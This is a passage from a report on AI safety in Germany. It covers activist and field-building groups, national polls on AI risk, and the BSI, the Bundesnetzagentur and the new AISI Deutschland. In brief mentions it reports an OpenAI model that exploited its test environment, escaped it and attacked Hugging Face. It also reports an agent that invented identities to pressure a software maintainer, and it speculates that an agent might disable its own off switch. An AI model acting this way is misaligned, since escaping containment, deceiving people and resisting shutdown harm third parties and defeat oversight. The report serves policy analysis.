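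The incubator follows a model from AI Safety Saarland, whose founder, Manon Kempermann, led the incubator's first round. Her group had already organised a talk with Anthropic that more than 300 people attended. Aachen, Tübingen and Berlin had groups before SAIGE existed, and in 2026 SAIGE helped people start groups in Frankfurt, Bonn, Kassel and Nuremberg. Frankfurt AI Safety offers reading groups and workshops, and its members can spend April to December on a project such as explaining AI safety in a video, repeating an important study or trying to make a model fail.

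Local organisers had asked for a national body for some time. In a comment on SAIGE's appeal, Martin Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin, wrote that an event like a German AI safety day is hard to arrange without one. Jonathan Mannhart, who runs a local group, wrote that a reading group often can't get anyone into a new career. SAIGE wants to take over some of the local groups' paperwork if it gets funding. Its largest plan for 2026 was a European Frontier AI Safety Day, mostly on policy, for about 230 people.

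### PauseAI Germany

Sonntagsblatt, a Protestant newspaper, reports that a Dutch software entrepreneur founded PauseAI in 2023. PauseAI says it has spent about $600,000 worldwide since then and has groups in more than 15 countries. The German branch had 101 members in January 2026, when it entered the Bundestag's lobby register. Two computer scientists, Benjamin Schmidt and Simon Skade, represent it there. Schmidt gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to work for the campaign full-time.

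PauseAI Germany's main demand is a ban under international law on developing superintelligence. According to Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026), the group wants governments to lift the ban only if scientists broadly agree that development is safe and the public strongly approves. It also wants independent safety tests before a model goes into use, international checks that states comply, and an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency to license large training runs. It wants Germany to press for such a treaty in the EU and the UN.

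PauseAI's demand for a treaty fits Germany's position, since the country has almost no frontier AI development to pause but can propose one. The group says the treaty must include the United States and China, so its demand faces the same difficulty as the proposal by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. PauseAI's entry included the comparison with the atomic agency in August, a month before he used it. People in AI governance have made this comparison for years, so the timing is only weak evidence that PauseAI influenced him.

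The demonstrations started very small. Berliner Abendblatt's *Demonstration für KI-Regulierung* put attendance at one Brandenburg Gate rally at about 20. Berliner Zeitung's *PauseAI-Aktivist Benjamin Schmidt fordert eine Pause für neue KI-Modelle* reports about 30 people at a rally there in September 2026, possibly the same one, and, by the organisers' count, about 90 in early November. On 14 November the group joined protests that it says took place in 17 cities in six countries. It also announced a rally in Munich for 28 November, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Kundgebung fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von KI*.

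Ninety people is three times as many as thirty, but still few for a capital of nearly four million in a year of alarming news about AI agents. The group has had more success collecting signatures. Its appeal for the 2026 AI summit asked for red lines and binding safety standards, and more than 150 German professors signed it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026). These demands are much milder than a ban, and signing the appeal does not imply support for a pause.

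The campaigners and the field-builders know each other. SAIGE listed Skade as a speaker, and Evander Hammer, one of PauseAI Germany's seven registered lobbyists, has helped run AI safety courses and supported SAIGE's fundraising appeal.

### From a first course to a job

A computer science student in Kassel who reads about the agent break-ins of 2026 and wants to work on the problem could take the following route.

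1. **Course.** She can join an online course or a local reading group. In Tübingen, she could take the university's master's course for credit. SAIGE's incubator starts with a two-week introduction, which people who have already taken a course can skip.
2. **Project.** She spends about eight hours a week on a research question with a mentor, from April to July, and presents her results along the way, as *Incubator (Spring 2026)* (2026) describes. Over eleven weeks that makes 88 hours, a little more than two weeks of full-time work.
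3. **Fellowship.** With the project as evidence of her ability, she applies for a full-time research programme such as MATS.
4. **Job.** She applies to a company, a university group, a think tank or a government institute.

She will probably have to leave Germany for the fellowship. MATS (2026) advertised an autumn 2026 round in Berkeley and London from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows receive a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing and meals. German universities start lectures in mid-October, so she would miss much of a semester. A summer round from June to August would overlap with the end of term, whereas SAIGE chose the incubator's dates to fit the German semester.

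A ten-week fellowship need not lead to emigration, but about 75 per cent of fellows have stayed on for another six to twelve months, according to MATS (2025). Of those who finished before 2025, 80 per cent now work directly in the field. By then their mentors, colleagues and references are mostly in Britain or California. London also has more places to work. Open Philanthropy, the American foundation, gave £640,000 over two years for one coworking space there, the London Initiative for Safe AI.

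Apart from the location of the programmes, the evidence that people leave Germany is mostly anecdotal. Naci Cankaya, who gave money to SAIGE, called the recent brain drain "massive". Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who has done research at MATS, thought the lack of structures in Germany makes some people move abroad, but that many more take other work where they live or never hear that AI safety is an option. Neither gives a number, and MATS's published totals don't show how many fellows came from Germany or went back. Some researchers have also moved to Germany, including two of Tübingen's three safety group leaders, who arrived from Lausanne and Cambridge in 2025.

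If Vazquez Nuñez is right, more people drop out between the course and the fellowship than leave Germany for London. A fellowship in Germany would help with both problems, because some people can't move abroad for family or financial reasons. SAIGE plans to set one up in Berlin, according to Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* (2026).

### Size and money

The table gives the latest figures found for 2025 and 2026. The crowdfunding minimum is the sum below which SAIGE would have received nothing.

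| Group | Size | Budget | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Berlin | 15 to 32 people on coworking days, 206 at its largest listed event | None found | None found |
| SAIGE | Two full-time staff, 22 mentors accepted in spring 2026 | No yearly total found; crowdfunding minimum of $50,000, later $5,000 | Its director, Foresight Institute, BlueDot Impact, Global Technology Risk Foundation, small donors |
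| PauseAI Germany | 101 members in January 2026 | 0 euros for lobbying in 2025 | No donations or membership fees in 2025 |
| Foresight's Berlin node | None found | None found for Berlin alone | Foresight Institute |
| Other local groups | None found | None found | Open Philanthropy, for the founder of the Aachen group |

Wang paid SAIGE's first costs herself and was its only full-time worker for six months. PauseAI Germany's figure will probably not stay at zero, because Schmidt now works on the campaign full-time and somebody has to cover his living costs. The 2026 entry should show whether the group pays them.

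### Criticism and the organisers' replies

One complaint is that the events in Berlin mostly advertise in English and that many participants come through effective altruism or computer science. Milbradt asked SAIGE for more material in German. Wang agreed that outreach needs it and said that twelve volunteers were already translating, but that using them for larger projects would take paid staff. SAIGE also worries that German engineers associate *Sicherheit* with factory inspections and dull compliance work, so it plans to describe the problem in terms from reliability engineering.

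Other parts of SAIGE's plan could limit who joins the community. To make sure that its incubator's graduates get hired, SAIGE wants to select participants for technical ability and interview them about "value alignment", apparently meaning whether they share its concerns. This would waste fewer places on people who only want to improve their CV. It could also turn away a car maker's safety engineer who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe but knows a lot about how complicated systems fail. AI Safety Berlin has no such filter for its coworking days and expressly welcomes newcomers to them.

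The groups also rely on a few donors, many of them foreign. BlueDot Impact is British, while Foresight and Open Philanthropy are American. The Global Technology Risk Foundation, which supported SAIGE's safety day, is probably the same body as the GTR Foundation, KIRA's largest donor, since they share initials. If one or two of these donors changed their priorities, several German groups could lose money at once. AI Safety Berlin has tried to widen the choice with an *Online Q&A*, attended by 41 people, on how to apply for a €9 million EU tender for safety research. The organisers had noticed that many AI safety organisations don't seem to apply for such funding. This kind of funding would suit research groups better than a volunteer network that needs rent for a few desks.

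Nobody knows how much good these groups do, which is the hardest criticism of them to answer. SAIGE says it can't quantify the effect of one of its own ideas, an introductory course. It also lists the risk that its graduates won't be good enough for MATS or a safety organisation and will go back to ordinary technology jobs, in which case it says the money would have been wasted. SAIGE defines success broadly, counting short contracts, fellowships and unpaid work such as educational talks as well as permanent jobs. A German student who leaves for Berkeley and never returns would count as a success, which makes sense if the aim is to reduce risk worldwide but less so if it is to build expertise in Germany.

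The praise on SAIGE's funding page is also weak evidence, because much of it comes from its advisers, mentors and friends, several of whom say so. MATS's figure of 80 per cent is flawed because the programme picks strong applicants, some of whom would have found a job in AI safety anyway. A fairer test would compare the careers of people whom SAIGE or MATS only just accepted with those of people they only just rejected. SAIGE could do a small version of this at almost no cost by keeping its applicants' addresses and writing to them a year later.

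## What do Germans think about AI risk?

PauseAI Germany is a small group, but many Germans share its main fear. In October, 49 per cent of people in a representative poll said they feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity, according to etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026). In the same poll, 56 per cent saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity. Since the figures add up to 105 per cent, at least 5 per cent of respondents hold both views, and probably many more do.

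Whoever pays for a poll usually chooses the questions. The digital industry association Bitkom published both the October poll, *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), and a broader survey from the spring, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). Its members sell AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate fears about it, but it had also campaigned for a national AI institute and could use the October results to support that. The Allensbach institute polled for the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), according to the agency report *Umfrage: Deutsche sehen KI überwiegend positiv*. YouGov polled for a policy briefing by the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), as the Protestant news agency epd reported in *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026). The market research company Ipsos (2026) compared 32 countries.

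In the table, quotation marks show a translated question. The other entries paraphrase the question from news reports.

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Sample in Germany | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, spring | Mid-February to mid-March | 1,003 people aged 16 and over, by telephone | "Do you see artificial intelligence more as an opportunity or more as a danger?" | 69% opportunity, 27% danger |
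| Ipsos | 20 March to 3 April | About 1,000 people aged 16 to 74, online | Agree or disagree: "Products and services that use artificial intelligence make me nervous" | 41% agree |
| Allensbach for the FAZ | 5 to 17 June | 1,047 people | Which terms do you associate with AI? | 77% progress, 55% loss of control |
| YouGov for the SZ | 11 to 14 September | 2,161 eligible voters | Should development of very capable AI pause if experts seriously doubt that the risks are under control? | 64% yes, 20% no, 17% don't know |
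| Bitkom, autumn | 5 to 11 October | 1,006 people aged 16 and over, by telephone | Do you fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity? | 49% yes |

Small differences between such figures mean little. If a share p of a random sample of n people gives a certain answer, the usual margin of error is:

m = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In a poll of 1,006 people, 49 per cent feared extinction from AI. The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 46 and 52 per cent. In the same poll, 47 per cent felt confident about AI that plans, decides and acts by itself and 49 per cent felt worried, which is a statistical tie. The margin of error assumes that everybody had the same chance of taking part, which isn't true of online polls because they miss people who are rarely online.

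### Which harms worry people?

Germans worry more about jobs in general than about their own, according to *Monitor Digital Working Society* (Marcinkowski, Keller et al., 2026), a survey of 1,647 people in January 2026. In a September forsa poll for the broadcasters RTL and ntv, only 20 per cent of working people were very or fairly worried that AI would take over a substantial part of their work within five years, according to the agency report *Umfrage: Mehrheit sieht KI als Gefahr für Demokratie*. The share was 25 per cent among women and 15 per cent among men. In the Ipsos poll, 45 per cent of working people expected AI to change their job within five years, and 16 per cent expected it to replace them.

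People who know more about AI don't seem to worry less about it. TU Darmstadt's *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 people conducted with YouGov. People whose work is easy to digitalise may have more reason both to learn about AI and to worry about it, so understanding AI may not cause the fear, even though the title suggests it does.

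Far more people worry about disinformation than about losing their own job. In the forsa poll, 89 per cent were very or extremely worried that they would no longer be able to tell AI fakes from real pictures, videos and news. In Bitkom's spring survey, only 50 per cent named misinformation as a concern. Bitkom offered respondents a range of worries, while forsa asked about fakes directly, which probably explains much of the gap.

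PCtipp's *Jeder Dritte nutzt mindestens einmal pro Woche KI* reports that in Bitkom's survey, 43 per cent worried about the security of their personal data, 42 per cent found AI opaque, and 41 per cent feared wrong results. The share who feared that AI would gain too much power rose by five points in a year, to 49 per cent. But the share with no worries doubled to 11 per cent, so opinion may be polarising rather than simply turning against AI.

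Allensbach found that 55 per cent feared losing control of AI in June, before the agent break-ins became public in July and provided a well-known case. Many respondents may have meant something quite ordinary, such as not understanding why a program made a decision. Bitkom's question in October was much more specific. Bitkom also asked about misuse, and 80 per cent considered AI in the wrong hands a danger to humanity, far more than feared AI acting on its own.

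Sixty-one per cent of people aged 65 and over feared that AI could wipe out humanity, compared with 34 per cent of those under 30. Young people were the most worried about fakes, with 97 per cent of 18- to 29-year-olds very or extremely worried. Older people also use AI less. In Bitkom's spring survey, only 30 per cent of those over 64 used it, so many of them knew the technology mainly from the news.

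### How much does the wording matter?

In Bitkom's spring survey, 69 per cent saw AI in general as an opportunity. When Bitkom asked a similar question about relationships and friendships, in results published in March, only 22 per cent saw more of an opportunity and 65 per cent more of a risk, according to The Star's *More than 50% surveyed in Germany believe AI will change social life* (2026). Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within weeks. People's answers depend on whether they think of AI as a tool for translating letters or as a replacement for their friends.

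The October figure of 56 per cent is 13 points below the spring figure, but the two polls asked different questions. The October question was about opportunities and risks for humanity, which prompts people to think of the worst case. Some of the difference may be a real reaction to the summer's incidents, but the two polls don't show how much.

The spring survey allows a fairer comparison because Bitkom had asked the same question a year earlier. The share who saw an opportunity fell from 74 to 69 per cent. This was probably a small real decline, because with about 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference of more than about four points.

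### Has opinion changed, and how does Germany compare?

Ipsos found that Germans became less nervous about AI products between 2025 and 2026, but also less positive about them. The share whom AI products make nervous fell from 46 to 41 per cent. The share who are enthusiastic about them fell from 45 to 37 per cent, and the share who see more benefits than drawbacks fell from 49 to 37 per cent.

Germans were also less impressed by AI than people elsewhere. A third said AI products had already fundamentally changed their daily life, the second-lowest share of the 32 countries, compared with 85 per cent in China. Only 38 per cent of working Germans said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, the lowest share in the survey, against an average of 62 per cent. Robert Grimm of Ipsos thinks views of AI also depend on how people see their country's future. Just 21 per cent of Germans expect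 AI to help the economy. They may also be sceptical because their employers have adopted the tools slowly or badly.

German caution has a benefit. In the Ipsos poll, 76 per cent of Germans said they check what AI tools produce, while 63 per cent of Indian and 52 per cent of Chinese respondents said they don't. But people tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, and the German sample excluded people over 74, who include some of the most sceptical.

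The best German series is the Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz, a university project that tracks opinion on AI through repeated representative surveys. Its current study began in early 2025 with 1,657 people. In July 2025, Lünich, Keller, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski reported that acceptance of AI had risen slightly in a survey of 1,651 people. By the January 2026 survey, interest in AI had fallen back slightly, and reservations had grown about its use for state security and political decisions. If the researchers kept to their half-yearly schedule, they ran the fourth and last survey in the summer of the agent incidents, and its results could show whether those incidents changed opinion.

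acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026) goes back further. The academy of engineering sciences has tracked German attitudes to technology in general since 2017 and finds them remarkably stable, with no growing pessimism. People accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker. Awareness has changed much faster. Lorch (2026), in *KI in aller Munde*, reports for Allensbach that 73 per cent had heard of AI or programs like ChatGPT in 2024, and 94 per cent in 2026.

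### Do people trust those who would enforce the rules?

A large majority of Germans support stricter rules when asked about powerful AI. In an October poll, 85 per cent wanted stricter rules for especially capable systems, and 92 per cent wanted an off switch for all AI systems. Such a switch would be hard to guarantee, because nobody can switch off every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and an agent might disable its own switch. The pollsters didn't ask whether people would give up open-weight models to get an off switch.

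In a 2025 Bitkom survey of 1,005 people about what the new federal government should do, 56 per cent wanted looser AI regulation so that Germany would become more competitive. If both results described the same people, at least 41 per cent would want both looser and stricter rules. These wishes can both be true of one person, who might want less paperwork for a factory robot and more control over the strongest models. That was roughly the government's own position by autumn 2026. But the 2025 question also made it easier to agree by giving competitiveness as a reason.

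The September poll on a pause is the most relevant to the strongest models. Support was high among voters of every party that epd lists: 72 per cent for the Greens, 70 for the Social Democrats, 67 for the Left, 63 for the Christian Democrats and 61 for the far-right AfD. That eleven-point spread is small for German politics. The pause these voters supported is much milder than the one PauseAI demands, because it would be temporary and would depend on serious doubts among experts. Some respondents may have been expressing trust in experts as much as fear of AI.

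Many Germans also support strict measures against AI misinformation. In forsa (2026), a survey dated 7 May for the campaign group Campact, 67 per cent wanted platforms to stop manipulated AI content from being uploaded, while 29 per cent preferred that they check it after it is published and someone complains. Among those under 30, 41 per cent preferred the later check.

The polls cover support for AI rules much more fully than trust in the people who would enforce them. Many Germans apparently want the state to restrain AI but are reluctant to let the state use it. The Meinungsmonitor found broad support for the state to deal with AI's effects on the labour market, but more mixed feelings about taxes and restrictions on business. In the Ipsos poll, 27 per cent were comfortable with AI helping to achieve national security and defence goals, while 60 per cent were not.

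Ipsos's published questions also cover trust in companies to protect personal data, but not trust in a regulator. The reported results from Bitkom, YouGov and Allensbach also do not show how many people trust the Bundesnetzagentur, the BSI or the European Commission to supervise AI. A person may want strict rules but doubt that any of these bodies understands the models well enough to apply them. Ministers who cite the 85 per cent as support for their own institutions therefore claim more than the poll measured.

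Many Germans are also wary of depending on foreign AI suppliers. In the spring, 72 per cent thought Germany relied too heavily on the United States for AI, and 67 per cent said they would like to use AI from Germany. But 71 per cent of AI users used ChatGPT, and only 4 per cent used Le Chat from the French company Mistral, which 77 per cent had never heard of.

### What do companies report?

Company surveys usually rely on one employee to answer for the whole firm, and "risk" in them often means risk to the business. In Bitkom's 2026 company survey, 34 per cent worried that AI threatened their firm's existence, up from 23 per cent a year earlier. They feared competitors and lost business rather than losing control of an AI model. In the same survey, 80 per cent saw AI mainly as an opportunity for their firm.

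In October 2026 the TÜV association and the BSI published a survey on AI and cybersecurity that is closer to AI safety. They asked more than 500 companies with at least 20 employees. In the previous twelve months, 17 per cent had noticed a cyberattack or attempted fraud in which AI had played or might have played a part, but only 6 per cent of all companies had a confirmed case. Of the affected companies, 90 per cent reported convincing phishing e-mails and 11 per cent reported faked audio or video. If the sample was close to 500, only about 30 firms had a confirmed case and only nine or ten reported faked audio or video, so the details are uncertain.

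The true number of attacks could be higher or lower, since a firm rarely knows whether a person or a model wrote a fraudulent e-mail. The answers about preparation are more reliable because companies know their own procedures. Among those that use AI or plan to, only 11 per cent had a special procedure for security incidents involving AI, and 25 per cent had no rules for such incidents. Of these companies, 69 per cent expected independent inspection to make AI safer. The TÜV companies sell inspections, which is a reason to be cautious about this last figure but not the others.

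Company surveys disagree even on how many firms use AI. Bitkom reported 57 per cent and the TÜV association 49 per cent. Friedrich and Kagerl found 24 per cent in a panel of about 15,000 workplaces (*Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, 2026), but they counted only generative AI, and their survey ended in early November 2025. The TÜV survey also left out the small firms that make up most of the German economy. The lowest figure is probably the most useful for a policy meant to reach every workplace.

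### How do the media present the risk?

News reports can frame AI as an economic opportunity, a security threat or a danger to humanity, and the frame affects which part of the issue readers notice. Researchers measure how common each frame is with a content analysis, in which they collect all articles on the subject from chosen newspapers over a fixed period and have several people classify each one independently. Comparing a few reports can't measure this, but it shows how reports present the same numbers differently.

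Two news reports on Bitkom's October poll emphasised different findings. Bitkom's own headline was that Germans want more AI safety. The retail trade site etailment opened with the fear of extinction, called the public's views ambivalent, and cited one expert, Bitkom's president Ralf Wintergerst, who supported the new national institute. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Umfrage* (2026) led with the off switch and quoted nobody. It reported the share who fear extinction only for the oldest and youngest groups, omitted the overall figure of 49 per cent, and rounded the 61 per cent of older people up to "around two thirds". Unlike etailment, it said when and how Bitkom had conducted the poll. Neither report quoted a researcher who could have explained how likely extinction is.

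Headlines on other polls simplify more. Allensbach's results appeared under a headline that Germans see AI mostly positively, although a headline that more than half associated it with loss of control would have been just as accurate. The headline of the epd report reported a large majority for a pause, and only the text mentioned that this majority had agreed on the condition that experts had grave doubts.

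Wählisch writes that Germany's planned AI institute gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's model Mythos against the country's financial system. He cites coverage by tagesschau, the public broadcaster's news service. Bitkom cited Mythos as a reason for a national institute, while Fox and his co-authors cited it as a warning about Europe's dependence.

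The danger Mythos posed to German banks depended on the model's abilities, on whether attackers had access to it or to something equally capable, and on whether the banks had unrepaired flaws. Anthropic reduced the risk of attackers gaining access for a time by withholding the model. Repairing flaws is up to each bank, and a bank with early access could use the model to find them before attackers did. A report that presents the model itself as the threat leaves out these flaws, which German banks and supervisors can do something about.

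The Science Media Center Germany, a non-profit organisation in Cologne, collects statements from researchers and sends them to journalists, who often have to find an expert within hours. On 23 July 2026 it sent out statements on an OpenAI model that had exploited a weakness in its test environment. Maksym Andriushchenko of Tübingen contributed, according to the center's *Maksym Andriushchenko, Ph.D*.

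This gives a local newspaper the same access to specialists as a national one. But many articles may also rely on the same few people, particularly since Germany has so few safety researchers. He has also helped test OpenAI's models, which readers of his statement would want to know.

None of these polls can show whether coverage changes opinion. YouGov asked about a pause just after former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity, and while the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. The news may have raised support, but there is no earlier poll with the same question for comparison. People who already worry may also read more about AI, so a link between reading and fear wouldn't show that coverage causes fear. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different articles about the same incident and then asking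 everyone the same questions. Bitkom could help at little cost by repeating its October questions word for word in 2027.

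## What do Germany's state AI safety bodies do?

Several state bodies apply the strict AI rules that most Germans want. The Bundesnetzagentur and older regulators supervise AI products, the BSI deals with attacks, and AISI Deutschland is responsible for assessing the most capable models and advising the government. The supervisors can make a company change a product, but AISI Deutschland can only report its findings.

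### Who supervises what under the KI-MIG?

KI-MIG (*Gesetz zur Marktüberwachung und Innovationsförderung von künstlicher Intelligenz*) is a law on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI. Market surveillance means checking products that companies already sell or use. An authority can ask for documents, test a system, and make the provider correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a market surveillance check may be the first time an official looks at the product.

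| Case | Body responsible |
|---|---|
| A bank's program for credit scores | BaFin |
| A firm's software for ranking job applicants | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI that helps to control a power grid | Bundesnetzagentur |
| A medical device that uses AI | The authorities that already supervise medical devices |
| An unlabelled deepfake in a broadcaster's programme | The state's media authority |
| A general-purpose model that gives dangerous help with a pathogen | The European Commission's AI Office |
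| An AI-assisted attack on a ministry's network | BSI |
| A minister's question about what a new frontier model can do | AISI Deutschland |

Many real cases would belong in more than one row. Suppose an attacker gets a bank's chatbot, built on an American model, to reveal customers' data. BaFin would look at the bank, a data protection authority at the leak, the BSI at the attack, and the AI Office possibly at the model. The division makes sense because BaFin already knows how banks lend money, which a new AI authority would have to learn. But every supervisor now needs people who understand AI, so the law gives the Bundesnetzagentur a coordinating role and lets it draw on the BSI. In its statement to the Bundestag, BSI (2026) welcomed this close link between the Bundesnetzagentur's market surveillance and its own technical expertise. The BSI was praising its own role, but high-risk systems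 must meet cybersecurity requirements, and it knows more about cybersecurity than any other federal body.

The AI Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany missed the date by almost a year. The cabinet approved a bill early in 2026, and Wildberger defended it in the Bundestag on 20 March. The Bundestag planned the final debate and vote for 11 June, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the law took effect on 29 July. Two days earlier, the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, so the authorities have until then to hire and train people for their largest task. Germany's delay mattered more for the AI Act's first bans, such as the one on emotion recognition at work, because these had applied since February 2025 without a German authority to enforce them.

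The Bundesnetzagentur started preparing before it had the formal role. From May 2025 to March 2026 it simulated a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a company develops and tests an AI product under an authority's guidance before selling it. Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) names Hesse's digital ministry and the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection as its partners. They worked through two start-ups' cases and produced a detailed roadmap of how the AI Act and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation fit together. The roadmap helps small companies work out which documents serve both laws. But a simulation with two cases can't show how the authorities would handle fifty applicants, or how strict they would be with a product that a company actually wants to sell.

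### The BSI's work on AI

The BSI opened its Saarbrücken office in 2021. One of the two AI units there works on security in AI. The other develops methods for evaluating AI systems and gives technical support to consumer protection, according to Kühn.

The agency also publishes advice for companies and auditors. Its AIC4 catalogue of 2021 gives auditors criteria for AI cloud services, including robustness, data quality and bias. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025), which the BSI wrote with its French counterpart ANSSI, advises companies not to trust a language model blindly, to limit what it can access, and to leave critical decisions to people. This advice addresses the hidden instructions in texts that CISPA's researchers described.

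Most of this work concerns AI that companies build into their own systems. The BSI has much less first-hand knowledge of the newest frontier models. It looked into the July incident in which an OpenAI model left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and it is in contact with Anthropic about Mythos. By late October 2026 it had not tested Mythos, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarises two government answers to parliamentary questions. Britain's AI Security Institute had published an evaluation of the model by early May.

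In its annual report in November, the BSI rated the threat to IT security as "tense to critical" for the first time, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz verschärft Gefahr durch Cyberangriffe* (2026). Criminals and states now use AI to search computer systems for weaknesses automatically, which leaves defenders less time to fix them. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said that many organisations overestimate their security and make attacks far too easy. The rating covers all threats and does not separate out the part due to AI.

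### Plattner's demands on autonomous agents

In October 2026 Plattner told the magazine Der Spiegel that the big AI companies in the United States and China paid far too little attention to security. She called for regulation beyond voluntary commitments and a body to check that companies comply, according to a dpa-AFX report of 22 October. Companies would have to prevent uncontrolled attacks by their systems or face questions of liability. She wanted the rules to start from technical questions about each agent: what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do.

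A digital number plate would be one way to answer the questions about ownership. The company running an agent would sign the agent's requests with a cryptographic key, and the computer receiving a request would check the signature against a public register. Investigators could then find the owner after a break-in.

But criminals wouldn't sign, and a website that admits anonymous people can't easily tell an unsigned agent from a person. The scheme would therefore work well only on sites that turn away everyone without identification. Agents can also invent identities. According to Wählisch, an agent that the British institute was testing in July 2026 created fake identities to put pressure on the maintainer of a software project. Rules about what an agent may do look more promising because the operator can enforce them through permissions, as the Tübingen experiments with shortcuts suggest.

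Plattner has a point about liability. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, but only private individuals can claim under it. If someone else's agent enters a company's network, the company must rely on other law and may struggle to show who was at fault. The dpa-AFX report doesn't mention which body she had in mind for the checks. The BSI is an obvious candidate, so she may have been arguing partly for her own agency.

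### How AISI Deutschland came about

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Germany endorsed a statement of intent supporting national institutes for AI safety "research, testing, and/or developing guidance". Germany took two years to act on this, although KIRA and others pressed for an institute in the meantime. Then Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it could find software flaws, and the German government at first had no access to it, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

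On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to found the AI Safety Institute. The institute was to analyse the abilities and risks of modern AI models, work with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards. The Decoder reports in *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* that its aim is to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany.

In July the government told parliament that it could not yet describe the institute's long-term legal structure, Pralle and colleagues report. In early August a spokesperson for the digital ministry said that a "nucleus" of staff at the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur was already working and was in contact with partners in France and Britain and with the EU's AI Office. The institute formally started in Berlin on 31 August, without a photo opportunity.

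For now, AISI Deutschland is a virtual institution, meaning two existing agencies supply its capacity. Its tasks are to assess models, advise the federal government, and pass security findings on to companies and civil society. The government wants it to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks. In a second phase, which has no known date, it will cover more subjects and have more resources.

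The BSI is responsible for security and the Bundesnetzagentur for safety, but the meaning of "safety" has shifted in news reports. In June, Newswav explained it as making sure that models do not become dangerous for humanity. When the institute opened, dpa-AFX gave only ordinary product errors as examples. A loss of control over a frontier model would presumably fall to the Bundesnetzagentur, since it is unintended. That agency regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways, and has no record of research on whether a model hides its aims.

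### Five open design questions

The industry association Bitkom and Pralle's team at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, have made the most detailed proposals. In the table, "undecided" and "none published" are based on public information as of mid-November 2026.

| Question | Bitkom | Pralle and colleagues | British institute | AISI Deutschland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, mass manipulation | Risks to national security, including from specialised models | Cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, loss of control | Security and safety of advanced models, more later |
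| Powers over companies | None | None, and clear separation from regulators | None | None, but two regulators run it |
| Legal form | Federally owned company | Federally owned company, if a law gives it enough freedom | Part of a ministry | Undecided |
| Yearly budget | 100 million euros over the first two years, then at least 75 million | No figure of their own | £66 million | None published |
| Location | Not discussed | Berlin | London | Berlin for the first phase |

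The table omits access to unreleased models because such access depends mostly on the AI companies, though getting it may be the hardest problem.

### How wide should the scope be?

Bitkom wants the institute to leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* also recommends keeping it out of data centres and competitiveness, so that politicians don't use it for their own purposes. Wählisch reports that researchers at DFKI, by contrast, want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals, public services and policing.

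In its Lobbyregister entry (2026), the KI Bundesverband cites the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks as a reason for a national institute. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter of 7 May apparently from the same association, cites British tests in which Mythos carried out multi-stage attacks on a simulated company network by itself. The letter points out that Europe had no access to models of this kind and calls for European cyber AI. The TÜV-Verband, which represents the inspection companies, wants the institute's research to produce methods that inspectors can use.

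Bitkom's narrower list is the more convincing starting point. If a hiring program treats women unfairly, a worker can already turn to the Bundesnetzagentur, but no German authority is responsible for finding out whether a frontier model can help make a weapon or evade control. The DFKI researchers' subjects are just as important, but an institute with a few dozen people would cover them badly alongside everything else.

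Cyberattacks alone would be too narrow a focus for the institute, which would add least there because the BSI already works on them. Biological risks need different specialists, such as those at the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health institute, who could judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous. However, the Robert Koch Institute isn't part of the nucleus.

Pralle and colleagues also argue that the institute should examine more than the general-purpose models with systemic risk covered by the AI Act. They give the example of genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences and may help to design a dangerous pathogen. The Act's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to these models because they can do only one kind of task. The proposal makes sense for a body without legal powers, which doesn't need an exact definition before it can examine a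 model. Pralle's team admits that defining the frontier very broadly could overstretch the institute.

### Can regulators run a research institute?

Nearly everybody agrees that AISI Deutschland should not regulate, and the BSI has said that the institute will carry out neither regulation nor market surveillance. But its staff currently work at two agencies that do both. The Bundesnetzagentur can't fine the developer of a frontier model, but Pralle and colleagues point out that it can ask the European Commission to act against one where this would help the agency's own supervision. A developer that shows the institute a flaw in an unreleased model might therefore worry that the information will reach another department of the same agency, and then the Commission.

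One proposal is for the institute to pass only general findings to the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, without naming developers. This would protect companies that cooperate, but so few companies build the strongest models that a general finding about a new ability might still identify the developer.

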